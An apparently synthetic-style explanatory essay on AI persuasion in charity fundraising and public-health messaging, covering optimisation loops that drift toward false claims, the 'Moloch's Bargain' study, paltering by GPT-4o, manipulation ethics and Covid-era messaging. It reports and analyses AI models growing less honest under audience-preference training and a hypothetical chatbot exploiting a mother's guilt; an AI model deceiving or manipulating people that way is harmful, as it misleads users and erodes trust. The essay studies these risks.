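Information about the issue changed opinions more than nearly any other strategy but raised signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. The combined strategy raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning at 21.2 and commitment escalation at 20.6. Even the weakest strategy had more than two-thirds of the effect of the strongest, so a charity would not lose much by avoiding the ones it dislikes.

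Across versions of the AI, how much people felt they had learned predicted how far their opinions moved, but not how many of them signed. The claim-volume account therefore explains changes in opinion better than it explains action. A charity that tests its AI by how far it moves opinions may get one that makes too many doubtful claims, while testing by donations may produce one that applies more pressure, such as by asking for a series of small promises that make refusal awkward. Such techniques may be manipulative even if everything the AI says is true.

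Both problems can occur together. Donors decide partly based on what they believe their money will do, and the AI that raised so much for Save the Children was instructed to give concrete facts about that.

### How honest messages lose

The random test that would tell the hospice's director what her AI gains can, if the software keeps repeating it, make the AI less honest without anyone intending it:

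1. The AI writes several versions of an appeal.
2. The software sends each version to a random group of donors.
3. The software adds up what each group gives.
4. The software sends the version that raised the most to everyone else.
5. The AI writes new versions modelled on the winner, and the test begins again.

No step in the method rewards accuracy. Suppose a nurse costs the hospice £25 an hour. The AI writes three versions of an appeal, and the software tests each on 1,000 donors. Everyone who gives sends £25.

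| Version | Is it true? | Gifts | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| "£25 pays for an hour of nursing" | Yes | 40 | £1,000 |
| "Last month we had to turn a family away" | Yes, but because of a burst pipe, not a lack of money | 46 | £1,150 |
| "£25 pays for a whole night of nursing" | No, a ten-hour night costs £250 | 52 | £1,300 |

The software sends the third version to the other 7,000 people on the list. If they respond in the same way, they give £9,100, which is £2,100 more than the first version would have raised. The director sees the last two columns, because those are what the software records. In the next round the AI starts from the claim about a whole night, and the true figure is no longer among the versions being tested.

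A false message can win even if false messages work no better than true ones, because a difference between 40 and 52 gifts per thousand could easily be luck. Suppose true and false versions are equally effective, and one in every three the AI writes is false. The chance that a false version wins any given round is then one in three, and the chance that one wins at least once in ten rounds is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%. The AI copies each winner, and donors won't correct the error by complaining if they don't notice it.

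El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran a loop much like this one. They had two small AI models write pairs of sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, played by another AI, chose the one they preferred from each pair, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. They then checked for five faults, such as misdescribing a product or spreading disinformation. Nine of the ten pairings of model and fault got worse after training, even though they had told the models to stay truthful.

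The faults often started out rare and stayed rare. One model misdescribed products in 2.3% of its sales pitches before training and 2.6% after the more elaborate of two training methods. The largest rise was in disinformation in the other model's social media posts, from 1.7% to 4.8%. The audiences were also simulated, though real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches 56% of the time. The experiment shows that training on what audiences like can make a model less honest, but not how fast this would happen to a model used by a charity.

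### What an accuracy check can do

An organisation can limit the loss of accuracy, because accuracy depends heavily on which model the organisation chooses and what it tells the model to do. Some of the AI models that beat the debaters and canvassers were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. In the levers study, training a model to copy successful conversations raised its share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points, but did not make it clearly more persuasive.

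In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested the simplest safeguard, an instruction to use only accurate arguments. Each American participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued for or against it.

| GPT-4o's task | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
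|---|---|---|
| **Argue for the theory** | Belief rose 11.9 points | Belief rose 4.6 points |
| **Argue against the theory** | Belief fell 12.9 points | Belief fell 11.0 points |

Among claims made in support of the theories, the share that was false dropped from 22.8% to 5.9%. Arguments against the theories lost little persuasiveness, and that loss could be due to chance. Since 91% of the theories were false, the facts usually supported those arguments. If fundraising works the same way, a hospice with a good case would lose little persuasiveness by telling its AI to be accurate, and much of the £2,100 in the example would be luck.

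El and Zou's models drifted despite a similar instruction, so the prompt alone may not be enough once an organisation starts training on results. Someone also has to check the winning version before it is sent. Health agencies could once do this by reading every message. *Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3, an early language model, wrote some excellent vaccine messages and some factually wrong ones, and recommended that health officials review them.

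Live conversations are much harder to review. If the hospice's AI had 580 conversations and made 37 claims in each, it would make more than 21,000 claims. Another AI could check many of them, as in the levers study, but not the ones that matter most to donors, such as the hourly cost of a nurse, which is in the hospice's accounts, not on the web. The hospice would do better to give its AI a short list of approved facts and block any figure that is not on it. That would make the AI less effective at changing opinions, but probably not much worse at raising money, since giving people many facts about a cause was the least effective way to make them act.

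Checking each claim would stop the message about a whole night of nursing but not the one about the family, because that one is true. Costello and colleagues saw the same weakness. Even with the instruction in place, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories somewhat by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context, a practice known as paltering. To catch paltering, someone at the hospice would have to compare what a donor will believe after reading the message with what happened.

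## When persuasion in a good cause becomes manipulation

An organisation can ensure that every claim its AI makes is accurate and still leave people with a false belief, as the hospice's message about the family it turned away would have done. It may therefore be treating people unfairly by manipulating them, which roughly means influencing them by bypassing or subverting their reasoning. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Most of their examples concern governments, but their tests also apply to a chatbot that a health agency or a charity runs.

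### One chatbot in three versions

Suppose a health agency sets up a chatbot for parents who are unsure about the HPV vaccine. The mother of a twelve-year-old girl writes that she has read about girls fainting after the injection and wonders whether the vaccine is worth it. The agency could have built the chatbot in three ways.

- The answering version has no target. It explains how common fainting is, how much the vaccine lowers the risk of cancer and what researchers don't yet know. If she asks for reasons to wait, it gives them.
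- The selective version has an instruction to get more girls vaccinated. Everything it tells her is true, but it picks the facts that favour vaccination and asks her to imagine her regret if her daughter got a cancer she could have prevented.
- The probing version has the same instruction and also looks for what makes her anxious. When she mentions that she was slow to notice an older child's illness, it infers that she still blames herself. It writes that a careful mother wouldn't make that mistake twice.

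If the vaccine is safe and the agency is right to recommend it, the remaining question is how far the agency may go in influencing a parent for her child's good.

### Nudges and the publicity test

The usual starting point is Thaler and Sunstein's defence of nudges in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge predictably alters behaviour by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding options or changing their costs much. Their standard example is a school cafeteria that puts healthy food first in the line, where students are more likely to take it, but still offers cakes further along. Thaler and Sunstein argue that the cafeteria has to put something first, so some influence is unavoidable and may as well do good.

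That argument applies less fully to a chatbot than to a cafeteria. The agency has to decide which fact its chatbot gives first, but it doesn't have to search a mother's messages for signs of guilt. Sunstein has also pointed out that reminders and warnings are nudges, and that most nudges are open rather than covert. This is a good defence of the reminders that parents in the Chinese trial received every four days, but it does little to justify the probing version.

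Thaler and Sunstein adopt the publicity principle from the philosopher John Rawls, under which a government should reject any policy that it could not, or would not want to, justify openly to its citizens. Such a policy would embarrass the government if it came out, and adopting it fails to show citizens respect. The answering version passes easily. The probing version almost certainly fails, because no health minister would want to announce that the department's software looks for mothers who blame themselves. The selective version probably passes, since the agency could say that it wants to protect children and that every statement is true.

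Immanuel Kant's older test is stricter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a plan fails if announcing it to an ideally rational public would defeat its purpose. An agency could defend the selective version at a press conference and still find that it stops working on mothers who have read its instructions. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the manipulation of choice*, also argue that a nudge can satisfy the publicity principle and still be unacceptable.

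Thaler and Sunstein wrote their principle for governments, which voters can remove. *Power to nudge* likewise defends nudging by public bodies, arguing that it need not put citizens under officials' control if it is done right. A vaccine charity has no voters, and although its donors can stop giving, a mother who uses its chatbot may not be a donor.

### Who is doing the deciding

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected in 2010 that it is not enough for a nudge to keep every option open. People also care about autonomy, their control over their own evaluations and choices, and some nudges diminish it. *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes their complaint about policies that "take advantage of people's psychological foibles for their own benefit". Giving someone reasons leaves her in control, whereas using a quirk in her thinking makes her choice partly the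 work of whoever designed the nudge.

On this view, the probing version is plainly objectionable. The mother's slowness to notice an older child's illness has nothing to do with whether the vaccine is safe, so the guilt moves her without giving her a reason. The appeal to regret is harder to judge. *The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) allows that a public campaign can respect people's autonomy when it makes a reason they already have more vivid, and the chance of cancer is a real reason. But the selective version never asks the mother to imagine her regret if her daughter had a bad reaction, and making only one side vivid changes how much weight she gives it.

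Her reason for hesitating also matters. Bovens distinguishes nudges that help people do what they already want from nudges towards something they don't believe is in their interest. The agency's chatbot is the first kind of nudge for a mother who means to book the appointment but keeps forgetting, and she may be grateful for it. The agency sends the same chatbot to mothers who have thought it over and decided against the vaccine, and for them it is the second kind.

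Thaler and Sunstein would answer that a nudge should serve the preferences people would have if they made no errors of reasoning. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, replies that behavioural economics has found no stable preferences of that kind. If the mother has no settled view, the selective version is helping to form one rather than helping her to act on one, which makes it more important that she forms it fairly.

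### Influence that the mother cannot see

Bovens also argued that nudges "work best in the dark", because people who learn how a nudge works tend to correct for it. To ask how much openness a government owes its citizens, he imagined one that tries to reduce obesity by splicing images of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for viewers to notice. Announcing the campaign would not make it acceptable, since nobody could tell when an image was on the screen or whether the government had added pictures of itself before an election.

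Bovens concluded that a watchful person must be able, at least in principle, to detect each instance of a government's influence, and that it isn't enough for the government to announce the type of influence it uses. Cafeterias pass this test because anyone can see which items come first in the food line.

A private conversation with a chatbot does badly on the same test. The mother sees only her own conversation, so she can't tell which facts the selective version left out, or that a father who wrote about money got a different set. If the agency published its instructions, she would know the type of influence, but she couldn't tell from the conversation how it had affected her. In that respect the selective version is closer to the carrot-eaters than to the cafeteria. But a mother who looked the subject up could discover the omissions, which was impossible for viewers of the images.

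In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The online kind uses information technology to covertly steer someone's decisions by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. On this account, persuasion and coercion are both open, because the person knows what is happening. The probing version fits the definition exactly, while the selective version fits part of it, since it hides its omissions but does not look for any weakness particular to this mother.

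That difference may disappear over a long conversation. In *'Hypernudge'* (2017), the legal scholar Karen Yeung described nudges that computers personalise and keep revising as they collect data on how a person responds. Unlike a cafeteria that sets out its food once, a chatbot can change its argument after every message. If the mother dismisses the appeal to regret, the selective version will try something else, and if she mentions her older child, it may well use that.

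The agency might not know which version it is running. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, point out that researchers usually give a persuasive chatbot a prompt of about a paragraph and have no direct say in its choices after that. An agency that wants the selective version and not the probing one therefore has to explicitly forbid the chatbot from using personal disclosures, then read transcripts to see whether the instruction worked.

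Even a chatbot that only answers questions can drift into manipulation. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 business consultants who used AI to analyse problems. When they challenged its answers, it often added more appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering. Consultants checking an analysis are in a very different situation from parents asking about vaccines, but a mother who disputes a chatbot's answer challenges it in the same way.

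### Whether influence survives disclosure

Researchers have often tested Bovens's claim that nudges work best in the dark, usually by telling some people about a nudge and not others. Most of these experiments used defaults, options that take effect unless the person changes them. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed the experiments and found that disclosure almost never weakened a nudge. The one exception among defaults with real consequences involved gifts to charity. People could give away part of a 50-cent bonus, and the share who gave something fell from 62% to 50% when the researchers disclosed the default. Other experiments on donations found no such drop.

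Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 comparisons from 23 publications and found that disclosed nudges changed behaviour somewhat more than covert ones. That advantage disappeared when they kept only the studies that also had a group with no nudge. So disclosing a nudge probably doesn't strengthen its effect much, but it doesn't seem to weaken it.

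The evidence has gaps. Defaults accounted for 88% of the comparisons, and only two studies took place outside a laboratory or an online survey. Most of the choices required little sacrifice. Michaelsen notes that in several experiments, at most about half of the participants could correctly answer a simple question about the disclosure they had just read. Some may have gone along with a disclosed nudge because the researcher who was paying them clearly wanted them to. The studies show that telling people about a nudge rarely changes what they do, but not that people who understand the nudge still follow it.

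In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. One group saw a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including which side to take, what method to use and an order to hide its aim. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points on a 100-point scale in that group, compared with 12.6 points among people who saw no card. A label saying only that the chatbot was an AI made no clear difference.

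People who read the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not clearly angrier. They favoured stronger penalties for the campaign and thought its methods less acceptable. They did not leave early, and wrote slightly more messages. But the experiment required everyone to complete two rounds of conversation, whereas a mother who saw such a card on her phone could close the chat.

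The two sets of results are consistent if defaults and conversations work differently. A default saves effort and indicates what the designer recommends, and it still does both after people are told about it. A persuasive conversation works partly because the listener takes it for information. When she learns that the other side is trying to persuade her, she has reason to discount what it tells her.

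The card revealed the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not separate their effects, so the halving does not show that half of the chatbot's effect was manipulation. Reading that a chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose might make people distrust even its sound arguments. A card that plainly stated the aim of a chatbot with no such instruction might weaken the chatbot's effect less. The researchers also chose policies on which people were easy to persuade, so the figure for vaccines could be quite different.

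### True facts and a false picture

The philosopher Rebecca Brown makes the strongest case against selective persuasion in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* (2025). She notes that writers on health ethics usually define persuasion as giving people reasons, distinguish it from manipulation and conclude that it is fine. She thinks they overlook that persuaders usually want a particular result and select the reasons that lead to it, which distorts the picture that all the evidence would give. On her account, a message can persuade and manipulate at the same time.

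A hypothetical example illustrates one practice she describes. Suppose that 7 in every 1,000 unvaccinated girls would one day get the cancer, that the vaccine would prevent 6 of those cases, and that 1 girl in 1,000 faints after the injection. In the answering version, the mother hears those figures, while in the selective version she hears that the vaccine cuts her daughter's risk by 86% and that only 0.1% of girls faint.

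Both statements are true, but the first is a share of a small risk and the second is a share of all girls, so the benefit looks hundreds of times larger than the harm. The honest comparison is six cancers prevented for every girl who faints, which is still an excellent argument for the vaccine. The mother would reach a good decision either way, but the selective version would give her a wrong idea of how likely the cancer was without the vaccine.

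Brown argues that when people speak to us, we assume they are telling us what is relevant. If a doctor praises a treatment and never mentions a drawback, the patient reasonably concludes that it has none worth mentioning. Public-health material often looks like a doctor's advice, with its neutral tone, numbers and references to science. Brown uses the term "sneaky persuasion" for material that looks like balanced information but aims at a particular outcome. She thinks it is wrong because it exploits the trust that communication depends on.

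She objects less to campaigns that shame people for smoking around children, because nobody mistakes them for neutral advice. She also accepts that some people expect health agencies to behave like used-car salesmen, which makes selective presentation less wrong in their case. But an agency can't tell which parents expect that, and misleading a parent who trusts it is worse than being candid with one who doesn't. A chatbot that invites questions looks even more like a source of information than a leaflet does, so her objection applies to it more strongly.

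Brown allows for exceptions in emergencies, especially where one person's choice could seriously harm others. She doubts that these exceptions cover advice about the listener's own health. Vaccination falls in between, since the mother is deciding for her daughter and the vaccine also protects people her daughter may later infect. But cervical cancer takes years to develop, so the agency has time to give the mother all the relevant information.

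An agency might reply that it never meant to mislead anyone and only told its AI to raise vaccination rates. Brown thinks manipulation probably does have to be intentional, but she also argues that some misleading effects are so predictable that a careful communicator would avoid them. It is now predictable, too, that AI models told to persuade will tend to select favorable evidence and overstate their case.

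### Manipulating people whom others manipulated first

Another defence of the selective version is that parents do not come to it with open minds. Others have already influenced them, so an agency that sticks to balanced information will lose. Bovens raises this worry in passing about governments that fight obesity while advertisers use every trick available. Wilkinson's *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?* develops it into an argument.

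Wilkinson's example is a Californian anti-smoking advertisement in which glamorous men light cigarettes, the cigarettes wilt and the women walk away. It played on a common male fear and blurred the difference between smoking being a leading cause of impotence and smoking being likely to cause it. But Wilkinson thinks it matters that tobacco companies had spent years presenting smoking as manly and sexy. He thinks using similar methods to encourage breast screening would be harder to justify because, as far as he knows, nobody had manipulated women into avoiding it.

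A health campaign could use manipulation to counter a tobacco company's manipulation in two ways. It could undo the company's manipulation, by jolting smokers into seeing that there is another side or by making them wary of everyone, which would give them more control over their choices. Or it could replace the company's manipulation with its own, so that smokers quit because the campaign now controls them. Wilkinson argues that these smokers would lose no autonomy, since they had none on this subject to begin with, and they would be healthier.

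He attaches conditions to the case for replacement:

- Undoing the manipulation must not have been possible.
- The health gain must outweigh whatever people give up for it.
- The campaign's methods must be no worse than its opponent's.
- The campaign must not slow people's recovery of their own judgement.

He also admits to feeling the pull of the thought that manipulating people fails to respect them, whatever anyone else did first.

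The mother's case doesn't fit these conditions well. The agency doesn't know that anyone manipulated her, and she may be hesitating because of a news report, a cousin's experience or a dislike of needles. If someone did mislead her, honest correction may work. In Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiment, telling the AI to be accurate barely reduced how much it weakened false beliefs. This is some evidence that the answering version could undo a manipulation, which would remove the main excuse for replacing it.

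The probing version also fails the condition on methods. A cowboy advertisement plays on a wish that millions of men share. Using software to find one woman's private guilt and exploit it is worse, and most anti-vaccine campaigns have not done that to her.

The claim that nobody loses autonomy also wrongly assumes that a manipulated person has no control left to lose. Control comes in degrees, and a mother whom two sides are manipulating at once may be less able to think than one who has heard only a slanted video. Anyone who believes that the other side started it can also use the argument. Many anti-vaccine campaigners sincerely think that drug companies and health agencies manipulated parents first, and they would claim the same permission.

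### McKenna's reply to the alarm

McKenna argues in *Sophistry on Steroids?* that someone who changes her mind because a chatbot gave her good arguments has responded rationally to new evidence. She has no general reason to trust AI less than people, who also lie and make mistakes. On most subjects she couldn't realistically think the question through alone, because everyone depends on others for most of what they know.

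He also doubts that AI will ever be much more persuasive than people, since humans are good at spotting those who don't have their interests at heart. Part of this is now out of date, because AI has beaten champion debaters and professional fundraisers in text conversations. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts that AI will be far more persuasive than any human within our lifetimes and warns that it may not be reliably truthful. But McKenna's argument about rationality doesn't depend on how persuasive AI is, because a very good argument is still an argument.

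His own worry is that AI lets whoever controls it flood public debate with arguments for one side, when people think better if they can find the main arguments on every side. Only a few companies can build such systems. He also uses a vaccine chatbot to illustrate a political problem. People who distrust the vaccine will see the chatbot as an illegitimate weapon, and ethical conditions such as "only argue for what is true" won't reassure them, because they disagree about what is true.

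So McKenna defends the mother against the charge of irrationality, but this doesn't excuse the agency. The mother may respond sensibly to each fact in the selective version and still be misled because she never saw the facts it left out.

### Where they part over the selective version

None of these writers would object to the answering version, as long as it stays what it claims to be. None of their arguments supports the probing version, since even Wilkinson's does not extend to methods worse than the opponent's. Their principles lead to different verdicts on the selective version, and a verdict often changes if the chatbot says at the start that it aims to persuade. None of them discussed this chatbot, so the table applies their principles to it.

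| | Selective version that looks like neutral information | Selective version that announces its aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Thaler and Sunstein** | Acceptable if the agency would defend it in public | Acceptable |
| **Hausman and Welch** | Objectionable where one-sided regret does the work | Still objectionable there, though she can guard against it |
| **Bovens** | Doubtful, because she cannot see the omissions | Better, because she knows to look for them |
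| **Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum** | Partly manipulative, because the selection is hidden | Probably not manipulative |
| **Brown** | Wrong, because it poses as information | Much less wrong, like an open campaign |
| **McKenna** | She is rational to respond to it, but the supply of arguments is lopsided | The same |

Much of the disagreement is about whether true reasons are enough, or whether they must also add up to a fair picture. Someone who thinks true reasons are enough will see presenting only the favourable ones as ordinary advocacy, like a barrister's speech. But in court another barrister argues the opposing case, and everyone knows which side each is on. Someone talking to a chatbot may hear no opposing case, and may assume the chatbot is impartial unless it says otherwise.

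Announcing the aim would meet most of the objections but would also make the agency's persuasion less effective, by about half if the result from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment carried over to vaccines. An agency convinced that each vaccination matters will be tempted to keep quiet, and the risk of doing so depends on what parents do when they find out.

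## What public-health messaging shows about trust

AI chatbots are too new for anyone to know how parents react on learning that a health agency used one to give slanted advice. But health officials chose words for their effect long before chatbots, and their choices during the Covid-19 pandemic are unusually well documented. In three cases from 2020, documents and officials' statements show what they said, what they knew and some of what they hoped to achieve.

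### The advice against masks

In the first months of the pandemic, American officials told healthy people not to wear masks. The best known was Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's institute for infectious diseases. He said on 31 January that store-bought masks don't keep the virus out, and on 19 February that there was "absolutely no reason whatsoever to wear a mask" in the United States (Greenberg, 2020, *As Trump criticizes, a look back at Fauci’s early coronavirus statements*).

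On 8 March 2020, Anthony Fauci told *60 Minutes* that masks may block some droplets but protect people less than they think, and that wearers touch their faces more. He also said that healthy people who bought masks could cause a shortage for those who needed them (CBS News, 2020), so his concern about supply was public by early March.

On 27 March, he connected the two points, explaining that when officials say people don't need a mask, "what we're really saying is make sure you prioritize it first" for those who do. He added that if there were plenty of masks, wearing one would give some protection. A week later, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised people to cover their faces in public.

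Officials say they changed their advice on masks because of new evidence. According to FactCheck.org's video *The Facts About Fauci and Masks* (2021), the CDC reversed its advice after learning how often people without symptoms spread the virus. This fits what Fauci told reporters in January 2020, that people without symptoms had never driven an outbreak of a respiratory virus. If only people with symptoms spread a disease, masks on everyone else do little to protect others.

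The supply of masks also mattered. In June 2020, Fauci said health officials had worried because masks were very scarce and health workers needed them. Critics took this as a confession of lying, in posts such as *Fauci Confirms Early in Pandemic, America Was Lied to About Face Masks* (2020) on the partisan blog Legal Insurrection.

The record supports both motives, but it doesn't show that Fauci believed in February that the public should wear masks and said the opposite. His remark of 27 March is the hardest to defend, because it means that "you don't need a mask" partly stood for "someone else needs it more". A listener who takes the first statement as medical advice gets a wrong idea of what a mask does. If she hears the second, she knows she is being asked to make a sacrifice and the real reason for it.

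Officials could have said that masks offer some protection, but that hospitals were running out of masks and people should leave them for nurses. Nobody knows whether enough people would have listened. In 2022 an interviewer asked Fauci whether he would take back what he had said about masks. According to PolitiFact, he answered, "I would have analyzed it a little bit better."

### The herd-immunity figure

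In December 2020, Fauci described how public opinion had influenced a number he gave. The number was the herd-immunity threshold, the share of people who must be immune before an epidemic dies out. Suppose that each infected person would infect *R* others if nobody were immune. If a share *p* of people is immune, each infected person infects only *R*(1 − *p*) others. The epidemic shrinks once that falls below one, which happens when

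*p* > 1 − 1/*R*.

Early data from China and Italy put *R* at about 3, which gives a herd immunity threshold of 67%. Most experts therefore said 60% to 70%, and at first so did Fauci. In about November he began to say 70% to 75%, and in mid-December he said 75% to 85%. The next day he told The New York Times, in an article reprinted as Deccan Herald's *How much herd immunity is enough*, that the true figure might be close to 90%.

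He said he raised his estimate because of new science and the polls. When only about half of Americans said they would take a vaccine, he gave an estimate of 70% to 75%. When newer surveys put the share at 60% or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit". He still wouldn't say 90% in public, because he feared it would discourage people.

New evidence alone could justify most of the increase in Fauci's estimate of the herd-immunity threshold. Scientists had learned that they had undercounted early cases and that crowded events could push *R* to 4, 5 or 6, which gives thresholds of 75%, 80% and 83%. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, agreed that the threshold could be 85% or higher, though he called this a "guesstimate". But the evidence can't explain why Fauci's estimate changed at the same time as the polls.

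He thought the answer lay somewhere between 70% and 90%. His earlier figure was at the bottom of that range, so he could say it sincerely, but people who heard it could not know that he had chosen it partly for its effect on them. The chatbot in the vaccine example likewise chooses which true facts to present for their effect, without the listener knowing. He could have given the whole range and admitted that he didn't know the threshold. The CDC's website took this approach, saying that experts did not know it.

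The interview made it easy to attack him. The Washington Times (2020) opened its story by reporting that he had admitted moving the goal posts according to what he thought Americans were ready to hear. That sentence correctly gave one of his reasons but left out the other. Anyone who had trusted the earlier figure now had reason to wonder which of his other numbers he had adjusted.

### Raising the sense of threat

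The third case comes from Britain, where a group of behavioural scientists called SPI-B advised SAGE, the government's emergency science committee. On 22 March 2020, SPI-B wrote *Options for increasing adherence to social distancing measures*, which the UK government has since made public. SPI-B noted that many people still didn't feel personally threatened, perhaps because few people like them were dying. It said the government should use "hard-hitting emotional messaging" to increase the sense of threat among the complacent.

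The copy of the proposal in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Evaluation of options for increasing social distancing* (2023) is marked as restricted to the government and SAGE participants, so the public did not see it when the advisers put it forward.

Critics, most prominently the journalist Laura Dodsworth in her 2021 book *A State of Fear*, later accused the advisers of planning to frighten the country. Some of the advisers replied that the government's frightening advertisements had gone against their advice. The paper partly supports both sides. It plainly makes the proposal, but on the condition that messages also tell people what they can do to reduce the threat, and it offers nine other options, such as clearer instructions, help with food and appeals to protect others.

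They graded every option on six criteria. Threat messages and appeals to responsibility got the same grades on five of them, including effectiveness. On the sixth, side effects, they graded appeals to responsibility "positive" and threat messages "could be negative". By their ratings, the government could have relied on appeals to responsibility and lost little. But they saw the options as complementary and said that change is greatest when several work together.

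The paper's stated aim is to make people keep their distance. It contains no instruction to exaggerate the risk, but its wording leaves room for exaggeration. A healthy 25-year-old who felt in little personal danger was mostly right, and a message that raised her sense of threat without correcting a mistake would have misled her. The appeals to responsibility would have been truthful, because she was a danger to other people.

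The advisers wrote the paper quickly, with two members drafting and nine commenting, and warned that it had received limited scrutiny. By 1 April, SPI-B's *Easing restrictions on activity and social distancing* (2020) reported that adherence to the rules was already high. The restrictions themselves could account for that, so it doesn't show whether threat messages were needed.

### When fear is fair

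A fear appeal, a message meant to change behaviour by making people afraid of a harm, is not always deceptive. People underestimate some dangers, and a frightening message can then make their beliefs more accurate. *Vaccine Confidence and Vaccine Hesitancy in Several Countries in Southeastern Europe*, a review of ten years of research, identifies complacency as a major cause of vaccine hesitancy, and earlier studies found that people who thought Covid-19 was a serious risk to them were more likely to accept a vaccine. In an outbreak, fear may also save lives by getting people to stay at home when a calm explanation would work too slowly.

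The evidence for using fear is weaker than it looks. Perceived risk correlates with vaccination, but this may be because people who already trust doctors both worry more and vaccinate more. SPI-B supported its proposal with a study from Hong Kong, where people who understood the risk well were more likely to keep their distance. This supports explaining the risk, which may or may not frighten people. The advisers took their condition about practical steps from a 2013 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies of fear appeals. People who are afraid and see nothing useful to do may stop listening.

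A message's effect also depends on who hears it. *When Behavioural Science Can Make a Difference in Times of COVID-19* reports that messages encouraging social distancing helped in some circumstances but tended to backfire among people who had begun distancing 37 or more days earlier, in some cases making them comply less. A national campaign can't avoid reaching such people, but a chatbot could ask how long someone had been distancing before deciding what to say. SPI-B had wanted messages suited to each person, since some people respond to rules, others to duty and others to personal risk. Being able to ask would also let a chatbot find out what each person fears most.

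Brown invents an example of how a campaign can go wrong even when the danger is well established. A health agency tells smokers about heart and lung disease, asks them to imagine their grieving families and shows them pictures of diseased lungs. All of these are reasons to quit, but they may make smoking seem worse without giving smokers a better idea of how likely these harms are. An agency could check its own campaign for this problem by asking people, before and after they see it, how large they think the risk is. If their answers move closer to the truth, the appeal to fear has helped to inform them.

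### What openness costs

In all three cases, officials feared that saying everything they knew would make people less likely to do what was needed. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested that fear in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. They ran experiments with more than 13,000 people, about half American and half Danish, and published their plans in advance. Some people read vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine, while others read open messages that disclosed either its good features or its drawbacks.

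The officials were partly right, because people who learned about the drawbacks were less willing to take the vaccine. But those people also trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. An agency therefore gains nothing by being vague about a vaccine with no real drawbacks. The choice is harder when a vaccine has a drawback that people would mind, because if the agency discloses it, fewer people will get vaccinated right away.

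In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen argues that openness is still the better policy. A doctor can discuss a real side effect with a hesitant patient and explain why the vaccine may still be worth having, but it is harder to help someone who hesitates because she suspects that officials are hiding something. Petersen expects the trust gained through openness to help when people need another dose or face the next health crisis. This is plausible, but the experiments measured how people responded to one set of messages and did not follow them to a later crisis.

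A second experiment gives less reason to worry about openness. In April 2021, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, randomly gave 2,928 British adults one of three vaccine messages. One was a persuasive text adapted from the National Health Service's website. The other two described the vaccine's risks and benefits and the quality of the evidence. People found these balanced messages no less trustworthy than the persuasive one, and those who were neutral or negative about the vaccine found them slightly more trustworthy, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Those are the people a vaccine campaign most needs to reach. However, people who trust a message may still not act on it.

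Stressing doubt is different from being open. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that in November 2025 the CDC changed its website at the direction of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a long-time campaigner against vaccines. The site had said that there was no link between vaccines and autism. The new text called that claim not evidence-based on the grounds that studies had not ruled out a link, even though a large body of research has found none.

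*CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), by Robert Böhm of the University of Vienna and colleagues, reports an online experiment that tested this kind of wording on 2,989 American adults. The wording raised doubt, lowered people's intention to vaccinate and increased their rejection of science. Böhm recommends that an agency that mentions uncertainty should also explain what the research as a whole shows and give a clear recommendation. The answering version of the vaccine chatbot would have to do the same, since listing every unanswered question without saying how much each matters would also give a mother a false picture.

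### Who gains and who pays

The trade-off is harder to manage because the gain and the loss affect different organisations at different times. A slanted message increases vaccinations within weeks, and the campaign can count them. People lose trust later, when they find out that the message was slanted, and this affects every health organisation that asks them for anything afterwards.

Suppose a country has twenty health campaigns, covering flu, measles, cancer screening and so on. One of them slants its messages and gains 1,000 vaccinations this year. Next year the press finds out, and each of the twenty campaigns, including that one, loses 100 people who would otherwise have followed its advice.

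| | Gain this year | Loss next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The campaign that slanted its messages** | 1,000 | 100 | 900 more people protected |
| **All twenty campaigns together** | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 fewer people protected |

Public-health campaigns face the same collective-action problem as the charities that share a list of donors. The temptation is stronger because a campaign's director may have a target to meet this year and may have changed jobs by next year.

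Openness has the opposite problem, because a campaign that discloses a drawback bears all of the immediate loss in vaccinations but shares the gain in trust with other campaigns. In experiments by Petersen and colleagues, disclosure raised trust in health authorities, which no single campaign can keep for itself. Campaigns left to themselves will therefore tend to be less open than they would like one another to be.

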